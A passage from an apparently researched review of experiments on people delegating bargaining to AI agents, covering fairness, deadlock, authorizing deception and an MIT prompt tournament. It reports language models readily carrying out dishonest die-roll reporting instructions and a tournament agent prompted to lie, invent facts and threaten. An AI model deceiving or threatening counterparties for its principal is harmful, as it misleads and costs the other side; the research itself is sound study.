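People who acted through agents were also less likely to accept unfair offers, and in a negotiation task they were less likely to reach agreement with an unfair counterparty. Fairer instructions can therefore cause more deadlock. Suppose a principal in the $100 game tells an agent to offer an even split and refuse anything under $40. Two such agents settle at $50 each. If one of them faces a tough agent that insists on $70, it refuses the remaining $30 and both principals get nothing. A flexible agent would have taken the $30. Two common measures therefore give different impressions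 of the fair agent, which looks gentle if judged by its opening offer but harsh if judged by its deal rate.

De Melo and colleagues think that programming an agent leads people to take a broader view, consider the other side's position and rely on norms such as fairness, while people who are bargaining in the moment focus more on the money. One of their experiments directly supports this explanation. It used the *strategy method*, in which people decide ahead of time how they will respond to each possible situation, and found that this could increase fairness even when no agent was involved.

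The same team found a related effect in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), where participants had to weigh their own comfort against a shared interest in the environment. Participants programmed self-driving cars to act more cooperatively than they did when driving themselves. The researchers concluded that programming the cars made short-term selfish rewards less salient. The experiment provides evidence about cooperation in a dilemma with fixed choices, where nobody makes offers or threats.

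### Willingness to authorize deception

In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) had reason to doubt that people who want fair agents would also want honest ones, since people often instruct lawyers and other intermediaries to behave less than ethically for them. Gratch worked on both this project and the fairness experiments.

The team wrote a questionnaire listing 17 tactics, which people rated from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). Ten items form a deception scale. Three of these describe misrepresentation, such as denying information the agent knows to be true. Three describe withholding, such as hiding the principal's real bottom line. Four describe displays of negative emotion, such as strategic anger. The other seven items cover friendly behaviour meant to build rapport and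 tough bargaining, such as extreme opening demands.

In the first study, 741 Americans recruited online imagined negotiating something important to them, such as a house or car purchase. The researchers told some that they would negotiate for themselves and others that they would program an agent. Average endorsement of deception was 3.86 among those negotiating for themselves and 4.17 among those programming an agent. The difference is clearly larger than chance would produce but small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. If one picked a person at random from each group, the one programming an agent would endorse more deception about 57 percent of the time.

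The increase in willingness to endorse deception was concentrated among less experienced negotiators. Among people negotiating for themselves, those with more experience endorsed more deception, but experience made no clear difference among those programming an agent, because novices were nearly as willing as experts. This matters for consumer agents because many of their users will be people who rarely haggle.

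A second study with 173 people found a similar gap, 4.00 against 3.74, but it was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against the first result, because a study this small would detect an effect of the original size only a little over a third of the time.

The questionnaire is a weaker guide to agents' behaviour than its wording suggests. The scale counts hiding one's bottom line as deception, though most negotiators would call it ordinary prudence and it requires no false statement. Participants in the first study rated withholding at 5.09 on average, compared with 3.69 for misrepresentation and 3.40 for negative emotion. Mell and colleagues report the effect of delegation only for the combined scale, so the increase could reflect a greater willingness to lie, to withhold information or to feign anger. They also do not report whether delegation changed participants'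 willingness to make extreme opening demands.

People may also understate how much they would lie in person, but admit more freely what they would let a machine do. Part of the difference between the two groups would then come from how honestly people described themselves.

The main limitation of these two studies is that nobody negotiated and no agent carried out the instructions. They measured which tactics people endorsed in a questionnaire, not whether an agent would use them. A language model might refuse to lie even if its principal had authorized it, or might bluff when its principal had never raised the subject.

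### After a tough opponent

The team's third study comes closer to real bargaining. *Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018) had already reported part of it, so the two papers describe the same experiment here. The later paper analyses 190 participants, who filled in the questionnaire as instructions for an agent they had supposedly just bought. They then negotiated themselves, for up to ten minutes, against what they believed was another participant's agent, and filled in the questionnaire again.

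Participants had to agree with an agent on how to divide 20 items whose value to the other side was hidden. Half of the agent designs used a tough strategy, in which the agent opened by demanding nearly everything, made one moderate concession and then made a series of much smaller ones. The other half made consistently fair offers. The researchers varied the agents' manners independently of their strategy. If a participant complained that an offer was bad, a nice agent apologized and asked what mattered to them, while a nasty one insulted them. None of the agents lied or withheld information, including when asked about their preferences.

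Tough agents scored 36.6 points on average and their human opponents 24.7, while fair agents scored 32.0 and their opponents 30.0. The agents' manners made no difference to the scores. The two sides' averages add up to 61.3 points with a tough agent and 62.0 with a fair one, so toughness mainly moved points from the person to the agent and barely reduced the total. The design helped to keep that reduction small, because every agent made a generous last offer if time was running out. Real agents with a tough mandate may have no such instruction.

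The negotiation also changed what people would authorize. The table gives average willingness on the seven-point scale.

| Tactic | Before and after a tough agent | Before and after a fair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 3.63, then 4.09 | 3.96, then 3.84 |
| Negative emotion | 3.59, then 3.99 | 3.93, then 3.50 |
| All deception items | 4.10, then 4.32 | 4.30, then 3.99 |

Participants who had met a tough agent became more willing to authorize lies, even though nobody had lied to them. Their willingness to authorize tough bargaining, which they had experienced, did not change. In Pruitt's terms this is close to escalation, since they answered one tactic with a heavier one. It differs from the usual kind because their agent would use the heavier tactic on whoever it met next.

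The change seems to have come from how the other side made its offers. Mell and colleagues found that losing points did not explain it, and insults had no reliable effect on endorsement.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's claim in its summary that people became "much more willing" to have their agents lie. On the combined scale, the rise after tough agents was not significant by itself, but the fall after fair agents was, and so was the difference between the two changes. The groups also happened to start at different levels, 4.10 and 4.30, and groups that start low tend to rise on a second measurement while those that start high tend to fall. The answers given afterwards differed by 0.33 points, which is within the range of chance given the paper's standard errors. The effect seems plausible but needs a larger replication.

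The team's second study only partly supports the idea that bad treatment teaches people to deceive. Overall, people with worse past negotiating experiences did not endorse more deception (the correlation between good experiences and endorsing deception was −0.05). A relationship appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how much experience people had. More experienced negotiators reported better experiences and also endorsed more deception, which could have hidden the relationship.

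If the effect is real, it could make a market harsher over time. People who faced a tough agent would be more willing to have their own agents lie, and those agents would then bargain with other people. Fair agents would have the opposite effect, which was at least as large in this experiment. But the participants had haggled themselves. A principal whose agent does all the talking may see only the final price, not how the other side behaved. That would weaken the effect, unless the agent reports the rough treatment or is influenced by the memory of it in its own later negotiations.

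### Dishonesty and vague instructions

The strongest evidence that delegating to machines makes people less honest comes from a study outside bargaining, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025). In its main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by misreporting. The task can show what people will ask of a machine, but because it has no counterparty, offers or deal to lose, it can't tell us whether delegation makes negotiations harsher.

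When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine. Among those who wrote explicit rules for what it should report, about 75 percent were honest. Among those who set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit and left the rest to the machine, only 12 to 16 percent were. Setting the goal to profit produced false reports without the person having to specify them.

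Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. Principals did not consistently ask machines for more cheating than they asked of humans. The agents' compliance differed more, with language models far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, and current ones may comply more or less often.

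A human representative who refuses to lie protects the counterparty from a principal's instructions to deceive, and some lawyers do refuse such instructions. With an AI agent, that protection depends on the model's training and any rules its provider has added. Two equally dishonest principals could therefore produce different amounts of deception if they used different models.

### Why programming has opposite effects

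*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest, although the experiments rule out some simple answers.

Deciding in advance does not reliably make people behave better. It increased fairness in de Melo and colleagues' experiments, but the participants who wrote explicit rules in advance for reporting die rolls were less honest than those who reported each roll themselves. In Druckman's analysis, negotiators who had planned a strategy beforehand yielded less than those who had only studied the issues, and this difference in preparation was one of the two strongest influences on yielding. Negotiators usually planned with members of their own group, which tended to make the group more cohesive, so group loyalty may account for some of the difference.

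The content of the planning probably matters more than its timing. Working out a response to every possible offer requires a person to think about what a fair one would look like, which planning how to win does not. A principal who asks an AI system "how do I get this price down?" is planning how to win, and may end up with a harder mandate than one who has simply explained what they need.

Another explanation is *moral distance*, the sense that one is less responsible for harm done through someone or something else. It could explain why novices in Mell and colleagues' first study were uneasy about deceiving people themselves but less so about having an agent do it. When the representative is human, both sides may feel this distance, since the representative and the constituents can blame each other. But moral distance cannot alone explain the die-roll results, because a machine filed the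 report in both conditions and honesty still fell from about 75 percent when participants wrote rules to below 20 percent when they set a goal.

That drop points to vagueness as an explanation, because a principal with a vague goal can want the gains from a lie without having to ask for one. This could be called a further form of moral distance, which would make the two explanations hard to separate. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because Mell and colleagues' questionnaire spelled out each deceptive tactic and people still endorsed slightly more deception for an agent. The effect sizes are at least consistent with both playing a part, since delegation had modest effects when people had to be explicit and a very large one when they did not.

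The fairness and deception results may also conflict less than they seem to, because a principal can want an even split and still want the agent to hide their bottom line. Mell and colleagues suggest that specifying a response to every offer made people more aware of fairness, while general tactics were easier to rationalize. They also point out that their questionnaire results are hard to explain if programming works by making people think about broad principles. The questionnaire items were about ethics in general terms, which should have prompted such thinking more strongly, but endorsement of deception went up.

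People who use language-model agents to bargain rarely write out a response to every offer. The employees in Anthropic's market gave only a short interview, and many consumers will write less, perhaps only "get me the best deal". That instruction is closer to setting the machine's goal to profit than to anything in the fairness experiments. Researchers could test the effect of instructions directly by randomly assigning people to give their agents a goal, a list of permitted tactics or a full plan for the same negotiation, then counting the lies and deadlocks in the transcripts.

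## People and language-model agents in the same bargaining game

Four recent experiments had language models bargain in the same games as people, whose pay depended on the result.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for agents that haggled over a used car. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, by Qian, Zhu and colleagues, compared people, language models and Bayesian agents in a game of trading coloured chips. Zhu and colleagues used the same game in *Choose Your Agent* to study people who could use AI help. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (2026), Fu, Hanaki and Wang had students divide points with either another student or a model.

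| Study | Did people delegate? | What people's pay depended on | What the researchers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imas and colleagues | Yes, the task required it | Surplus their agents won | Instructions and outcomes |
| Qian and colleagues | No, people and models played separately | Gains in one of two games | Offers, responses and outcomes |
| Zhu and colleagues | They had access to a delegate in one game and chose each turn whether to use it | Average gain over three games | Offers, responses and outcomes |
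| Fu and colleagues | No, they faced a person or an AI | Points from one of ten rounds | Offers, responses, outcomes and reported feelings |

The main results cover offers, refusals and gains, not threats or lies, so harsh bargaining would show up mostly as greedy offers and failed deals.

### How principals' traits reach their agents

In Imas and colleagues' experiment, agents negotiated the sale of a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles. The seller could trade it in for $18,000 and the buyer could go to a dealer and pay $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote two mandates, one for an agent selling the car and one for an agent buying it. These "strategic playbooks" also had to work if the numbers changed. Participants saw good and bad examples and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked, so they had far more preparation than the short interviews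 in Anthropic's Project Deal provided. The bonus was the average surplus from the two roles, divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents always split the surplus evenly earned $2.

For the human baseline, people bargained with each other in real time over the same car, each as buyer or seller. The talks ended when they agreed or ran out of rounds.

With these limits, every failure to agree was a deadlock. Outcomes clustered at no deal and at an even split, a price of $20,000. Results varied at least as much among agents as among people.

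Results can vary widely without harsh bargaining. If half of all sales closed at $19,000 and half at $21,000, the average price would be the same as if every sale closed at $20,000, and no surplus would be lost. Deadlocks also widen the spread of results, because they leave some pairs with nothing. The finding is better evidence that agents built on the same models don't all bargain alike than of harsh bargaining. It also suggests that thousands of agents are less likely to share one tough mandate, at least when people write their own. Mandates would presumably vary less among people who accept a provider's default prompt.

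A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt, so some of the variation in results was bound to be chance. Imas and colleagues matched agents with different counterparties and found that results also depended systematically on who had written an agent's instructions, or playbook. Participants' individual characteristics accounted for about 17 percent of the variation. The agents had no information about these characteristics, so their influence must have come through the playbooks. Embeddings of the playbooks, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, accounted for 63 percent. Much of what mattered in a playbook therefore could not be predicted from the traits the researchers had measured.

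Imas and colleagues expected practice runs to strengthen the link between principal and agent, because people write a prompt with some outcome in mind. Someone who expects a hard negotiation can keep revising the prompt until the agent bargains that hard. But agents did not simply bargain as their principals would have. Some effects of gender and personality were the reverse of those seen when people bargained directly, so a group that does badly in person might do well through agents.

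*Agentic Interactions* uses the term *machine fluency* for the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it effectively pursues its principal's goal. The experiment paid all participants for the same thing, so differences in their results should mostly reflect this ability rather than different goals. Fluency varied a lot, and participants' characteristics partly predicted it. According to the paper, fluency could become a new source of economic inequality.

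People who lack fluency in instructing agents could also make bargaining harsher by accident. Suppose a buyer writes "never go above $19,000" as an opening stance but forgets to say when the agent may go higher. If the seller's agent won't accept less than $19,500, the two will deadlock over a sale that both principals wanted. The paper uses the term *specification hazard* for the related risk that a model will fill gaps in its instructions by pursuing objectives its principal cannot inspect.

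Paying everyone to maximize surplus hides whether people would otherwise have asked for fair treatment of the other side, as they did in de Melo and colleagues' experiments.

Using better models made little difference in the car experiment. But Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents traded books on behalf of employees, found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Both findings can be right, because the influence of instructions depends on how much they vary. Participants in the car experiment each wrote their own playbook, whereas Anthropic varied the instructions itself when it re-ran its market.

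### Conciliatory language models and demanding optimizers

Qian and colleagues gave people and machines identical starting positions, so differences in how they bargained could not come from what their principals wanted. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone. For each other colour, every player has a private value between 10 cents and $1. The players take turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for chips of another, for nine turns in all. The other two each accept or refuse, and if both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade. Players cannot send messages, so they cannot threaten or plead.

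The 216 people played in groups of three. The researchers then replayed the same games with groups made up entirely of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents or Bayesian agents. None of the people had an agent bargain for them or played against one.

A Bayesian agent starts with every possible set of chip values for the other players and rules out those that conflict with their responses. On its turn, it multiplies its gain from each possible trade by the probability that someone will accept, and proposes the trade with the highest result. For example, it would choose a trade that gains $3 with a 40 percent chance of acceptance (an expected gain of $1.20) over one that gains $1 with a 90 percent chance ($0.90), even though the first will usually fail.

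Groups of Bayesian agents captured the most surplus, between 74 and 80 percent of what was possible, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o captured between 54 and 69 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro between 42 and 45 percent. In the three-colour version, GPT-4o captured 62 percent and people 59 percent.

People and GPT-4o differed much more in their offers than in their scores. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, in some cases five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Other models usually accepted these offers. Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other agents often refused.

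Those refusals did little harm. The Bayesian agents made tough offers but accepted any trade that gained them something, however lopsided. They refused an offer only when accepting would lose money, never to punish greed, and each refusal gave the others information about their values. Many people would refuse a profitable but insulting offer, so the success of Bayesian agents against each other does not show that their approach would work on people. Qian and colleagues add that frequent rejections could do harm where the parties meet again or care about their reputations.

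People's habit of swapping equal numbers of chips also cost them money. Suppose a green chip is worth 50 cents to both players, while a blue chip is worth 60 cents to one and 90 cents to the other. The first player would lose 10 cents by swapping a blue chip for a green one, so if they insist on equal numbers, they will never sell their blue chips. Trading two blue chips for three green ones would gain each player 30 cents, but a rule of equal numbers, which seems fair, prevents that trade.

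### Why equal surplus can hide different conduct

When players pay in green chips, which are worth the same to everyone, the price only divides the surplus, as it did with the bicycle. The total is the same whether the seller charges a low price or a high one. If every player in a group is generous, each recovers from the others' offers what it gives up in its own, whereas a generous player would steadily lose money to a demanding counterparty. Qian and colleagues did not test mixed groups, but they expect that people who recognize a conciliatory model might bargain more aggressively in response.

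People and language models can also reach equal totals while making different mistakes. In one of the study's examples, a player trades nine red chips for nine blue ones and gains $1.80. On the next turn someone proposes ten for ten, which would have gained the player $2.00, but the player has only one red chip left. Language models often ended up in this position because they committed their chips early, while people more often had the chips for a better trade and failed to make it.

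GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both date from 2024, and later models may not bargain as softly. The prompt can also change a model's performance greatly. Qian and colleagues found that the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash could not reliably propose valid trades, but Zhu and colleagues later wrote prompts with which the same model outperformed people. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, reports that the best models now negotiate as well as MBA students. It also finds that models differ in how much they deceive, how accurately they calculate and how well they follow instructions, which comparing deal outcomes alone would not show.

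### Who gains when people can delegate

Participants in the car experiment, like those in the prompt-writing tournament of *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), sent off an agent to negotiate by itself. Zhu and colleagues' participants could instead decide turn by turn how much to hand over. They played the chip game three times, in random order, with a different kind of help available each time:

- an adviser, which recommended a move that the player could change
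- a coach, which commented on a move that the player had drafted
- a delegate, which chose a move and made it, with no chance of a veto

All three used the same model. Copies of it playing against each other captured 59.5 percent of the possible surplus, compared with 53.7 percent for groups of people.

Forty-four percent of participants said they would want the adviser in another game, 19 percent the delegate, 15 percent the coach and 21 percent no help. Many of those who preferred the adviser liked staying in control.

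Their groups did best with the delegate, however. Access to it raised the share of possible surplus that groups captured by 8.4 percentage points over the human baseline. The adviser added 0.6 points and the coach 2.6, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The delegate result is tentative because, if access had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 3 percent of the time, or 10 percent after correcting for the three comparisons.

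The adviser's recommendations were about as good as the delegate's moves, but people often didn't use them. Players asked the adviser for help with 55 percent of their offers and changed 29 percent of the offers it recommended, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. After hearing from the coach, they changed about 30 percent of their draft offers and only 4 percent of their decisions to accept or refuse. The experiment's design may explain part of the gap with delegation. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal and the model used about 11 of them, which left less time to consider advice but didn't affect players who had delegated.

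There was no sign that delegates earned more by taking from people who bargained for themselves. In delegate games, players who never used the delegate to make an offer averaged 21.8 percent of their group's possible surplus, while players who did averaged 20.1 percent. People in the baseline without AI averaged 17.9 percent.

Zhu and colleagues describe the benefit to non-users as robust in their introduction, but their own analysis gives reasons to doubt this. The benefit is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Non-users also chose to play by hand, and good bargainers may have been more likely to make that choice. If good AI offers helped everyone, non-users would probably have gained in the adviser games too, since those games produced a similar number of accepted AI offers of similar quality. But non-users in those games did no better than the baseline.

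The experiment shows more about agents' offers than about their refusals. Players let the delegate make 49 percent of their proposals but only 26 percent of their responses to other players' proposals, so people still made most of the decisions to refuse a trade in the delegate games.

### Refusals when the counterparty is an AI

The interface in Zhu and colleagues' game did not show whether an offer came from a person or a model. Fu and colleagues studied what people do when they know which one they are facing. Their 78 participants divided 100 points in each of ten rounds, with up to three stages of bargaining per round. The first player makes an offer. If the second player refuses it, the second player makes a counteroffer. If the first player refuses that, the first player makes a final offer. If the second player refuses the final offer, both get nothing.

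Delay reduces the value of both players' shares, especially the second player's. At the second stage, the first player's share is worth 60 percent of its face value and the second player's 40 percent. At the third stage, the figures are 36 and 16 percent. If both cared only about points, the first player would offer 16 and the second would accept, because the first player could wait until the final stage and take nearly everything, worth 36 points by then. To prevent that, the second player would have to counteroffer 60 points at the second stage, where they are also worth 36. That would leave the second player 40 points, worth only 16.

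One group of 26 students played each other. A second group played GPT-5.4, whose points went to nobody. A third group also played GPT-5.4, but the model's points could become another participant's pay.

| | Person against person | Person against AI | Person against AI, with pay for a person at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 points | 38.2 points | 38.3 points |
| Even splits among those offers | 27 of 130 | 9 of 130 | 11 of 130 |
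| Opening offers under 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds without a deal | 11 of 130 | 5 of 260 | 0 of 260 |

People offered the AI an average of 3.5 points less than they offered each other, but they were no more likely to refuse low offers from the AI than from a person. In surveys afterwards, those who had faced an AI reported less anger and disappointment. They were less likely to say they had retaliated against unfair offers, and slightly more likely to say they had probed for the other side's minimum. People seem to have made lower offers and reacted more calmly because they treated the AI more instrumentally.

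Any division of the points was better than none, so every round without a deal was a deadlock. When people played each other, 11 of the 15 rounds that began with a refusal ended in deadlock, compared with 5 of 38 when people played the AI whose points went to nobody. Fu and colleagues judge these numbers too small for separate analysis, and a few stubborn students playing ten rounds each could account for much of the difference. If the difference holds up, a first refusal is more likely to lead to deadlock between people than between a person and a model.

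The model's own behaviour could be part of the reason. After refusing an opening offer, GPT-5.4 made an average counteroffer of 58 points, compared with 27 when people refused offers from each other.

GPT-5.4 could also be tough, however. When it made the opening offer, it proposed giving the other side exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. It also refused between 17 and 19 percent of people's offers under 50, although its prompts contained only the rules, its role and the state of play. Nearly all of these refusals left it with fewer points than it would have received by accepting. A counteroffer of 58 left it 42 points, worth only 16.8 after the delay. A person who refuses at a loss may get some satisfaction from punishing an unfair offer, but a principal whose agent does this unasked simply loses points, unless a reputation for toughness brings in something later. The game differs too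 much from chip trading for a direct comparison with GPT-4o, but these refusals are a reason not to treat softness as a fixed feature of language models.

The third group is closer to real delegation, where a person receives the agent's gains. Its members accepted nearly all of the AI's low offers, and every round ended in a deal. Fershtman and Gneezy's proposers, who bargained through human delegates, may have benefited from the same reluctance to hurt a third person. An agent might therefore get better terms by mentioning the person it represents.

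The payment rule makes this result harder to interpret. Each participant in the third group had a 50 percent chance of receiving the points an AI had earned against somebody else. To avoid steering participants, the researchers told them only that their pay might depend on the AI's earnings. Participants had to work out for themselves that their own choices could affect another person. Anyone who wrongly thought that generosity to the AI would raise their own pay also had a reason to accept. The survey suggests that most understood the rule, though many said it had little influence on their decisions.

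Results differ on whether people refuse unfair offers more often from an AI or from a person. Fu and colleagues cite a repeated ultimatum game (Borthakur and colleagues, 2025) in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a person. In the last five rounds of the Osaka experiment, people were instead more likely to refuse an unfair offer if it came from a person. Fu and colleagues suggest that, with experience, people came to see unfair human offers as deliberate but continued to blame a machine less.

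## A tournament of instructed agents: which styles end in deadlock

GPT-5.4 refused low offers in Fu and colleagues' experiment although nobody had told it to be tough. But in an online competition that MIT researchers held in February 2025, the agents' style was meant to come entirely from their instructions. Vaccaro, Caosun, Ju, Aral and Curhan describe the competition in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They took the format from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who invited experts to submit strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and played them all against each other.

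### Entrants, exercises and the round robin

The competition drew 278 people from more than 40 countries. Each wrote a prompt for an agent that had to be able to negotiate in any role. Of the 197 who entered the final round, 37 percent reported considerable or extensive negotiating experience, so the group was not typical of consumers.

Entrants first practised on the sale of a used lamp. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table, an exercise the entrants had not seen. The entrants then learned their agents' results and had five days to test revisions. The final round had three exercises: the sale of a used chair, a job contract and a rental contract.

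The chair exercise was distributive. The seller could sell the chair to a store for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one there for $120. Any price in between suited both sides, so there was always a surplus of $80 to split, and every failed sale was a deadlock. The job and rental exercises were integrative. The two sides negotiated several issues, and each side was scored in points. Each side got 500 points if they failed to agree, far fewer than in the average deal.

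All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024. The organizers told each agent that it could walk away. They also told it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the entrant's advice, which makes the competition a good test of mandates but a poorer guide to agents that keep their model's default behaviour.

Every agent met every other agent twice in each exercise, once in each role. The final round had 197 agents, so each exercise produced 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations. Early versions of the paper give a total of about 120,000 negotiations, which is roughly the number in the final round alone. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the business school's press release for the version in the journal *PNAS*, gives a total of over 180,000. The 2025 version gives the exact number, 180,098,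 and the effect sizes.

### Scoring the prompts

The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasized warmth and how much it emphasized dominance. Warmth meant friendliness, empathy and a nonjudgmental understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive, firm or forceful in pursuing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers independently scored a random fifth of the prompts, and agreement with GPT-4.5's scores was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect.

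These scores describe what entrants asked for, not what their agents did. Dominance also covers more than contentious tactics. GPT-4.5's instructions listed advice on setting an opening offer or using one's best alternative as examples of dominance, and most negotiation teachers would call that basic competence. The main analysis did not count threats or lies.

### Warmth, dominance and deals

Agents reached a deal in 75 percent of the table negotiations, 68 percent of the chair negotiations, 69 percent of the job negotiations and 63 percent of the rental negotiations. In the chair negotiations, the rates for individual agents ranged from 40 to 86 percent.

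Warmer agents reached more deals in all four exercises. In the final round, the estimates imply that 50 extra points of warmth would raise a deal rate of 60 percent to about 71 percent. The paper rounds its coefficients, so the true figure could be anywhere from 66 to 76 percent. In the table exercise, the same change would raise the rate from 60 percent to about 80 percent.

The next table shows how an agent's own gain changes with 50 extra points of warmth or dominance. A dash means the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero.

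| Exercise | Warmth, completed deals | Warmth, all talks | Dominance, completed deals | Dominance, all talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | −$6 | +$6 | – | – |
| Chair | – | +$3 | +$4 | +$3 |
| Job | −33 points | +112 points | +28 points | – |
| Rental | −90 points | +226 points | – | – |

Warm agents generally got slightly worse terms when they closed a deal, but they closed enough extra deals to do better overall. Dominant agents got better terms in two of the exercises.

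Warmth and dominance together explain about 1 percent or less of the variation in gains from one negotiation to the next. Much of that variation comes from whether the agents reach a deal, and the counterparty also affects it. But small differences add up over hundreds of negotiations. The 226 points in the rental exercise are slightly more than the standard deviation of agents' average scores (208).

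Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse. The regressions suggest that this was due more to coldness than to assertiveness. In the main analysis, dominance had no clear effect on the deal rate in any exercise. When the researchers added the counterparty's style to the analysis, a more dominant counterparty made deals less likely in the table exercise but not in the other three. Principals who want a firm agent therefore don't have to instruct it to be cold.

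Deadlock caused almost all of the surplus that agents lost in the job and rental exercises. When agents reached a deal, warmth had no clear effect on the two sides' combined points, and a 50-point increase in dominance lowered that total by well under 1 percent. Warm agents asked more questions, about one extra for every five messages, but there is no sign that the answers helped them find better trades.

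### Two agents selling the same chair

One entrant modelled an agent on Donald Trump's book *The Art of the Deal* and named it after the book. Its prompt, which scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth, told it to lie about deadlines, invent facts, issue threats and use personal attacks if necessary. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, and its many deadlocks reduced the value it claimed.

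"Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. It was prompted to put rapport above everything else, but also to open with an extreme offer and use whatever it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal, so its friendliness was partly a way of bargaining hard. It did well at closing deals, claiming value and leaving a good impression.

The paper reproduces one negotiation over a chair by each of two selling agents, The Art of the Deal and Therapist 2.0. Both opened at $150, $30 more than the store's price. The Art of the Deal came down to $140, turned down an offer of $125 and then ridiculed one of $120, and the buyer left for the store. Its principal was left with the $40 that the store would pay for the chair. Therapist 2.0 came down in steps to $126, added a cushion and made the sale.

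The buyer in this transcript said it left because of the price, although MIT Sloan's headline attributes such walkouts to intolerance of ruthlessness. The two sellers differed in how much they lowered their prices as well as in their manners. A prompt that asks for coldness may also produce smaller concessions, and the warmth score can't separate the effects of the two.

The transcripts also show how weak the model was. Therapist 2.0's buyer paid $126 for a chair and cushion when it could have bought a similar chair for $120, so its principal lost out unless the cushion was worth at least $6. The Art of the Deal had instructions to lie, but it truthfully told its buyer that the store would pay only $40. An agent called "Mr. Nice Guy" asked for $100, and the buyer replied that the store charged $120 and asked for a price closer to that. Mr. Nice Guy could have agreed and earned more, but it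 dropped to $90 and eventually sold for $80.

Better models, such as those that matched MBA students in PieArena, would make fewer of these mistakes, and their deadlock rate could be quite different. The effect of style may differ too, since aggressive instructions made little difference in Anthropic's Project Deal, which used newer models.

### How many deals a tough agent can afford to lose

A tough agent can gain more per deal than a warm one but less on average, because more of its talks fail. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 90 percent of its talks and gains $45 per deal, while a tough agent reaches a deal in 60 percent and gains $60. If failed talks count as zero, the warm agent averages 0.9 × $45 = $40.50 per negotiation and the tough agent averages 0.6 × $60 = $36.

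The ranking reverses when the tough agent's deal rate exceeds 40.50 / 60 = 67.5 percent. An agent that gains a third more per deal than the warm agent can close a quarter fewer deals before its principal is worse off.

The same calculation explains why warmth was a net benefit in the rental exercise. The average deal there was worth about 2,700 points to each side, compared with 500 for a deadlock. Giving up 90 points per deal is worthwhile if it raises the deal rate by about 3 percentage points, and the estimated increase was several times that.

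The best style for one principal can be much worse for the other side. Suppose the surplus in the invented example is $80, as it was for the chair. Against the warm agent, the counterparty gains $35 in 90 percent of talks, an average of $31.50. Against a tough agent that reaches a deal in 67.5 percent of talks, it gains $20 per deal, an average of $13.50. The tough agent's principal is no worse off than with a warm agent, so the counterparty bears the entire loss from the extra deadlocks.

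The competition's results support the same conclusion. In all four exercises, a principal gained more from a warmer counterparty than from a warmer agent of its own. In the table exercise, a 50-point increase in warmth was worth $13.50 to the principal when it was in the counterparty and $6 when it was in the principal's own agent. Principals who consider only their own results will therefore tend to choose less warmth than is best for the two sides together.

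Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may put up with cold treatment. The chair's buyer could go to the store, but a tenant with only one possible landlord has no such alternative, so a tough agent for that landlord might stay above its break-even deal rate.

### Prompts that hardened between rounds

The 157 people who competed in both rounds wrote less warm and more dominant prompts in the second, on average. The researchers suggest that competitive pressure caused the change. If so, entrants drew the wrong lesson from the preliminary round, where warmth was associated with higher gains and dominance made no clear difference. According to Walsh, many had assumed a ruthless agent would do best.

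Entrants knew the final round would include more complex negotiations, so a less worrying possible explanation is that they added detailed advice about opening offers and alternatives. GPT-4.5 would have scored that advice as dominance even if the entrants didn't want to be harsher.

The prizes also affected what entrants asked of their agents. They included public recognition, a training course and admission to a conference, and the judging criteria were value claimed, value created, speed and the impression left on the counterparty. Someone selling a chair in real life has less reason to care about that impression, so ordinary principals might write colder instructions than the entrants did, though they might also put less effort into tactics.

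### Tactics that work only on software

The overall winner, "NegoMate", used chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its prompt made it analyse its role, priorities, limits and likely counterparty before negotiating, and hide this analysis from the other side. It came first in points earned, second in the impression it left and third in value created. Few people would repeat a full analysis before each of several hundred negotiations. In Druckman's review of human experiments, negotiators who planned a strategy tended to yield less. NegoMate's results suggest that an agent can prepare thoroughly without being unpleasant to deal with.

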